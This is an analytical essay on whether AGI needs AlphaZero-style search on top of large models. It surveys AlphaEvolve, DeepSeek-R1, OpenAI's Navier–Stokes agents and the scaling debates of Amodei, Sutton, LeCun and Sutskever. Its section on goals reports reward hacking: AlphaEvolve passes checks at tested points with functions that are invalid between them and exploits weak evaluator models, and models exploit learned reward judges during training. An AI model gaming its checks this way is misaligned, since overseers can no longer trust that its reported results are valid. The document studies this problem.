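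The available descriptions of the Olympiad system don't specify how the model chooses which lines of reasoning to continue, whether it has a separate value network, or whether anything in the system resembles a search tree. The Olympiad's graders confirmed the answers but didn't examine the system. Hassabis's statement that the approach was inspired by AlphaGo is therefore hard to assess. It could refer to a search algorithm or just to the general idea of comparing options and learning from success.

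### Search over programs

More is known about AlphaEvolve, which searches over computer programs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had also been used in chip design, DNA sequencing and electricity grids.

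AlphaEvolve improves a collection of programs while its language model stays the same, so it doesn't learn in the way AlphaZero does. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the discovery happens entirely at inference time, without any training on the target problem.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and explained how it limits the compute it needs. In its usual mode, it writes programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates that uses little compute. This is a good answer to Patel's objection about running a large network at every node, at least for problems that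 a program can score quickly.

Experience with AlphaEvolve also supports Hassabis's claim that a better model needs less search. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from the best ones, although it also gives them more feedback. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record at a lower total cost. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

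Human guidance made a large difference too. In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve at first fell well short of the best known result. The researchers then told it only that a result that good was possible, and it eventually matched the record. They concluded that the system is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight.

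### Ten thousand agents

The largest public example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The group produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly 15 million times what DeepSeek-R1 used on an average competition problem. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

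Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and the staff made several of the choices that a search algorithm would make in AlphaZero. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that would prove the equations well behaved, and others the versions that would disprove it. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with others. The staff had started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, which gave them a hint about where to look.

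OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model or how the agents within a group divided the work and decided which ideas to drop. The result shows that a very strong model can solve a famous open problem through an enormous amount of exploration, but not whether any part of the system used tree search or how much the same model could have done with a hundredth of the agents.

### Strict and broad readings of the thesis

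Whether these results confirm Hassabis's thesis depends on what he meant by search and planning. On a strict reading, AGI needs an explicit tree search like AlphaZero's, run on top of the model and guided by learned values. On a broad reading, any method counts if a trained model uses inference compute to explore and check options. His answer to Patel in 2024 supports both readings, since he spoke of "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms on top" but also of chaining lines of reasoning together. His 2026 essay fits the broad reading better, because in it he counts AlphaEvolve among AlphaGo's successors.

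| System | How it explores | Explicit tree search? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | tree of proof steps | yes | Lean, at every step |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one long chain of reasoning | no | known answers and tests, in training |
| o1 | one long chain of reasoning | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Deep Think | several lines in parallel | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| AlphaEvolve | changing population of programs | no | scoring program |
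| Navier–Stokes agents | communicating groups | not disclosed | Lean, after the proof |

The evidence for the strict reading comes from AlphaProof and from the board games of Schultz and colleagues. Both show that tree search is useful when a program can define the moves and check the result exactly, but neither shows that it is necessary. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest evidence that it isn't, because it reached o1's level without tree search and its method is public. Deep Think won a gold medal, beating AlphaProof's score in a fraction of the time and without Lean. This also suggests that tree search is unnecessary, but the evidence is inconclusive while Google keeps the method private. Defenders of the strict reading can still argue that harder problems will need tree search, though nobody has shown this yet.

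The broad reading has done much better. Every system in the table uses extra computation to explore possibilities, and most get better results with more of it. Hassabis also deserves some credit for timing, because seven months before o1 appeared, he said that large models lacked this. But the broad reading is a much weaker claim. It is close to the idea that a model should think before it answers, which many people who believe that scaling is enough would accept.

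### The problem of goals

As a search gets better at raising a score, it also gets better at doing so in ways its designers didn't intend. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function that is positive everywhere, but a program can only test it at a limited number of points. A search can then find a function that passes at every tested point but is negative somewhere between them. When the researchers used cheap language models in the setup, AlphaEvolve exploited those models' mistakes as well.

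A correct score can still guide a search poorly. One problem is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but it gives no credit for near misses. The researchers got better results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which showed when the search was getting closer to a solution.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with learned judges. It did not use neural networks to score mathematics and coding, because models learned to exploit them during large-scale training. General helpfulness could not be scored by rule, so DeepSeek used neural networks there, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked the same problem. This makes it difficult to extend AlphaZero's method to ordinary tasks, since tasks without exact rules need a learned judge.

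AlphaEvolve partly supports Hassabis's reply to Patel that it is usually possible to state a goal for a scientific problem. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but mathematicians had already stated most of these problems precisely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They could eventually specify their goals, but a large part of the research was working out the specification themselves.

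Lean removes most opportunities for cheating within a proof, but it doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask, or whether a theorem is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues, including Hassabis, write that research mathematics also involves building theories out of new concepts, and that giving AI a sense of mathematical taste or beauty remains an open question. Hassabis's definition of AGI would require something like that taste.

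## Whether scaling alone is enough, and other proposed routes to AGI

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason well without tree search, so supporters of scaling can ask why developers need to add anything to large models. Hassabis's first two premises are that large models will be part of AGI but probably won't be enough alone. Some critics think that scaling is enough, and others think that large models are the wrong place to start.

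### The scaling hypothesis

When Patel put the strong form of the hypothesis to Hassabis in 2024, it was that enough compute, applied to a wide enough range of data, produces intelligence. The best quantitative support comes from scaling laws, which predict a model's training loss from its size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

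L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, L is about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and lowers L to about 1.81. The gains are predictable but shrink, and the loss can't fall below 1.69. The strong hypothesis therefore needs a further claim, that small reductions in prediction error will keep bringing new abilities until the model is generally intelligent.

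Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a broader version, which he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed it. He thinks clever new techniques matter very little and that seven factors matter most. These are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors that keep a huge training run numerically stable.

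The objective can be to predict text or to reach a goal through reinforcement learning. Amodei said that reinforcement learning now scales just as pre-training did. On mathematics contests, each doubling of training time improves a model's results by about the same amount, and Anthropic sees this pattern on many other tasks. His list doesn't mention inference compute separately, but OpenAI has treated it as another thing to scale since o1.

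The two sides are much closer than they were in 2024, when Hassabis could contrast large models with systems that also learn by reinforcement and think before acting. Laboratories have since built large models that do both, which Amodei counts as a success for scaling and Hassabis can count as a success for his thesis. Hassabis doesn't fully separate scaling from innovation either, since he told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". They still disagree about whether the remaining gaps call for new inventions.

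Amodei's and Hassabis's doubts also overlap. Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main technical doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would learn to do such tasks, because he already saw skills carrying over from tasks with checkable answers. Hassabis's premise about specifying goals is also weakest for tasks that are hard to verify.

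### Search as a way of scaling

Amodei called his hypothesis basically the same as "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had eventually beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a problem. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. One of his examples was Deep Blue, which won through massive search while many researchers were trying to program in how people understand chess. He also pointed to Go, where programs combined search with learning from self-play.

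So anyone who believes in scaling should want to scale search too. In practice, they have to decide how to divide compute between training and search. Jones measured this trade-off for Hex.

Sutton's argument counts more strongly against another of Hassabis's preferences, hybrid systems such as AlphaGo, which combine neural networks with designed components like Monte Carlo tree search. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was very interested in these systems. Asked whether a model with a lot of hard-coded parts could ever count as AGI, he said no, then added that it depended on what "a lot" meant. By Sutton's reasoning, a planning mechanism that a system learns will eventually outperform one that people design. DeepSeek's experience with tree search fits this prediction.

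But Sutton's essay isn't an argument for today's large models either. He wanted agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than ones that contain existing human knowledge. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton in 2025, told Amodei that Sutton was sceptical of language models. Patel paraphrased him as saying that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need a specially built training environment to learn Excel.

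Amodei answered that these environments are meant to produce general ability, not a list of skills. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction and it generalised poorly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the Web, generalised much better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as the tasks become more varied. He admitted that it was a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people need far fewer, but guessed that it doesn't matter, because training also has to supply some of what evolution gave the human brain.

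### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, set out Sutton's alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people already know. They proposed that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a student's exam results, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer.

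Silver and Sutton's best argument is about the limits of imitation. A system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which a system can't do if it only reasons the way its data taught it. Their example of the better approach is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Because it started from human proofs, AlphaProof supports Hassabis's proposal at least as well as theirs.

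Hassabis mostly agrees with the case for learning from experience, but disagrees mainly about starting without human knowledge. He told Patel in 2024 that research on learning from scratch was valuable because the same algorithms should also work in a system that already has some knowledge. He also praised AlphaZero as an active learner, whose choices determine what it experiences next. According to IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the transcript of a February conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he thinks machines will need to experiment actively to develop scientific taste.

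Using rewards from the real world brings back the problem of choosing the right goal. An AI tutor rewarded for exam results may learn to teach to the test. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could adjust which measurements count toward the reward, but the system would then depend partly on human judgment again.

### LeCun's different base

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found AMI Labs, agrees with Hassabis that AI needs to plan. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that generates several sequences of actions, predicts the result of each with a world model, and chooses the one whose predicted result best meets its objectives. But he would train the world model on video and other sensory data rather than build it on a language model. The world model would predict an abstract summary of what happens next, because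 details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree are unpredictable and rarely matter.

One of LeCun's arguments against language models is that their errors compound. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The argument is much weaker now because reasoning models do recover, and OpenAI's agents wrote far more than 1,000 tokens on the way to their Navier–Stokes proof.

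His argument about the physical world has held up better. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would work out the law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. A planner that relied on such a model could fail as soon as conditions changed. LeCun's design faces the same risk, because a model trained on video can also make good predictions for the wrong reasons.

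There is some evidence that his approach can work on a small scale. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot data. It could then move objects with a robot arm by searching for actions whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal. This is planning by search over a world model, without a language model, but tasks like picking up a cup are still far from general intelligence.

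Hassabis rejects LeCun's view of language models, although their success surprised him. In the transcript from Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suggested that language contains more information about physical reality than linguists thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their experience of the world.

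Still, Hassabis shares some of LeCun's doubts. AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports that in June he doubted whether models that improve themselves only through text and code could reach AGI, because intelligence requires understanding the physical world. Unlike LeCun, he wants to add that understanding to large models rather than start from something else.

### Sutskever's case for new research

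Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a different case in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

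Sutskever also stressed the importance of the value function, and thought that emotions might serve as one for people. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. When Patel brought up DeepSeek's difficulty in judging unfinished reasoning, Sutskever was confident that deep learning could solve it. If he is right, deep learning would remove one of the main obstacles to AlphaZero-like search over reasoning.

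Hassabis mostly agrees with Sutskever that new ideas are needed. In a conversation published in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that AGI might still need breakthroughs comparable to transformers and deep reinforcement learning. But he gives scaling equal weight. Their research plans are difficult to compare further because Sutskever has not explained what he thinks the missing idea is.

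### What the results of 2026 can settle

The ARC-AGI-3 test seems well suited to testing Sutskever's complaint about generalisation. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that when the test launched in March, people could solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gave 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

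The result shows that systems built on large models can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, but it is less clear why they succeeded. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and about 30 points of that score depended on the setup. Developers had also known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games.

The research group Epoch AI found weaker performance when it tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

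This gives Hassabis only limited support. Relying on a first attempt looks like a lack of search, but a model that prefers its own worse work would also choose badly among several attempts. In AlphaZero's terms, its value estimates are poor, and more search could make it more confident in a bad choice. Amodei could answer that more reinforcement learning on a wider range of research tasks would correct both faults.

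Neither result can show who is right, because current models combine scale, reinforcement learning and inference compute, and companies improve all three at once. A better experiment would vary one while holding the others fixed, as Silver and colleagues did when they switched off AlphaGo Zero's search. Outsiders can change how much inference compute a model uses, but they can't retrain it with less data or without reinforcement learning.

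### Posing new problems

Both evaluations also leave out the most demanding part of Hassabis's definition of AGI, because people chose the games and research tasks. He told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He thought coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as a Millennium Prize problem was much harder than solving a difficult problem. OpenAI's agents have since solved one Millennium problem, but mathematicians had chosen and stated it long before.

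Hassabis's own criteria for choosing problems show why it is difficult to find good questions through search. He looks for an enormous space of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn the structure of that space, and a clear objective. Go and protein folding meet all three criteria. But nobody has a formula for how interesting a question is, so a search for good questions has no clear objective.

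Game design is the more promising of his two examples, because a program can at least test a new game by playing it. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes him asking whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could also have invented the game. *Evolutionary Game Design* (Browne and Maire, 2010) described Ludi, a program that bred new sets of rules, played the games and scored them on dozens of measures. One of its games, Yavalath, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses, went on sale. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including Hassabis, used AlphaZero to find out how nine variants of chess would play at a high level.

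In those projects, people chose either the measures of quality or the variants to try. A large model could propose many more unusual rules, and self-play could eliminate games that were shallow or unfair. This combination could plausibly produce a very good game. Recognising one that deserved centuries of study would be much harder. Hassabis wants several inventions of that quality before he considers a system a candidate for AGI.

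His other example, now known as the Einstein test, is to train a system only on knowledge from before a cutoff date and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis gave the cutoff as 1910 in the conversation with Manyika and as 1911 at the Indian Institute of Science. Both times he said current systems would fail.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions. There was too little experimental data to infer them from, and they could not be deduced because they were the starting point. Zahavy proposes world models that follow the laws of physics as a source of the experience that language models may be missing. World models are also one of Hassabis's ingredients for AGI.

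But a cutoff of 1910 or 1911 gives the system some of those assumptions. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The mathematics of curved spaces also existed. Connecting these ideas and finding the right equations would still be an extraordinary achievement, but Einstein had already posed the problem. The test may therefore measure problem-solving more than Hassabis intends.

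Early attempts have mostly failed. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics. Nick Levine and colleagues used a cutoff of 1930 and found that their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because later information had slipped into its training data.

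These failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. Historical text is scarce, so the test removes most of the data that makes large models capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that even the largest models trained on such text correctly recalled only a modest share of events from before their cutoff. A success would also be hard to interpret unless developers could rule out leaks of later text into the training data.

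Modern models have the opposite problem, because their training data already includes the later discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations gave existing results a new meaning. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% when the researchers disguised them, and guessing would give 50%. Even with the names disguised, it recognised relativity every time from the formula. The experiment used a small model and only five cases, but it tested the kind of judgment that a search over theories would need.

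There is also evidence that AI can contribute new concepts. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes Mullainathan as calling this real conceptual progress. Mullainathan said the system built on ideas from the mathematical literature but introduced small new abstractions rather than relying on brute-force search. This result makes it hard to accept Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of forming new hypotheses, although introducing small abstractions within a stated problem falls far short of developing a new theory of physics.

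A large model with search might meet Hassabis's standard if developers could teach it which ideas are worth pursuing. Govindan Rangarajan, who spoke with Hassabis at the Indian Institute of Science, suggested training a model as an apprentice to one great scientist, because feedback from many people tends to reward average ideas. Hassabis thought such taste also has to come from doing research, and he called it probably the hardest thing for machines to copy. He told Manyika that human experts would supply the conjectures and hypotheses for the next decade or so. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast of AGI within two to three years that Kanchwala reported in October, because a system that met Hassabis's definition could supply them itself.
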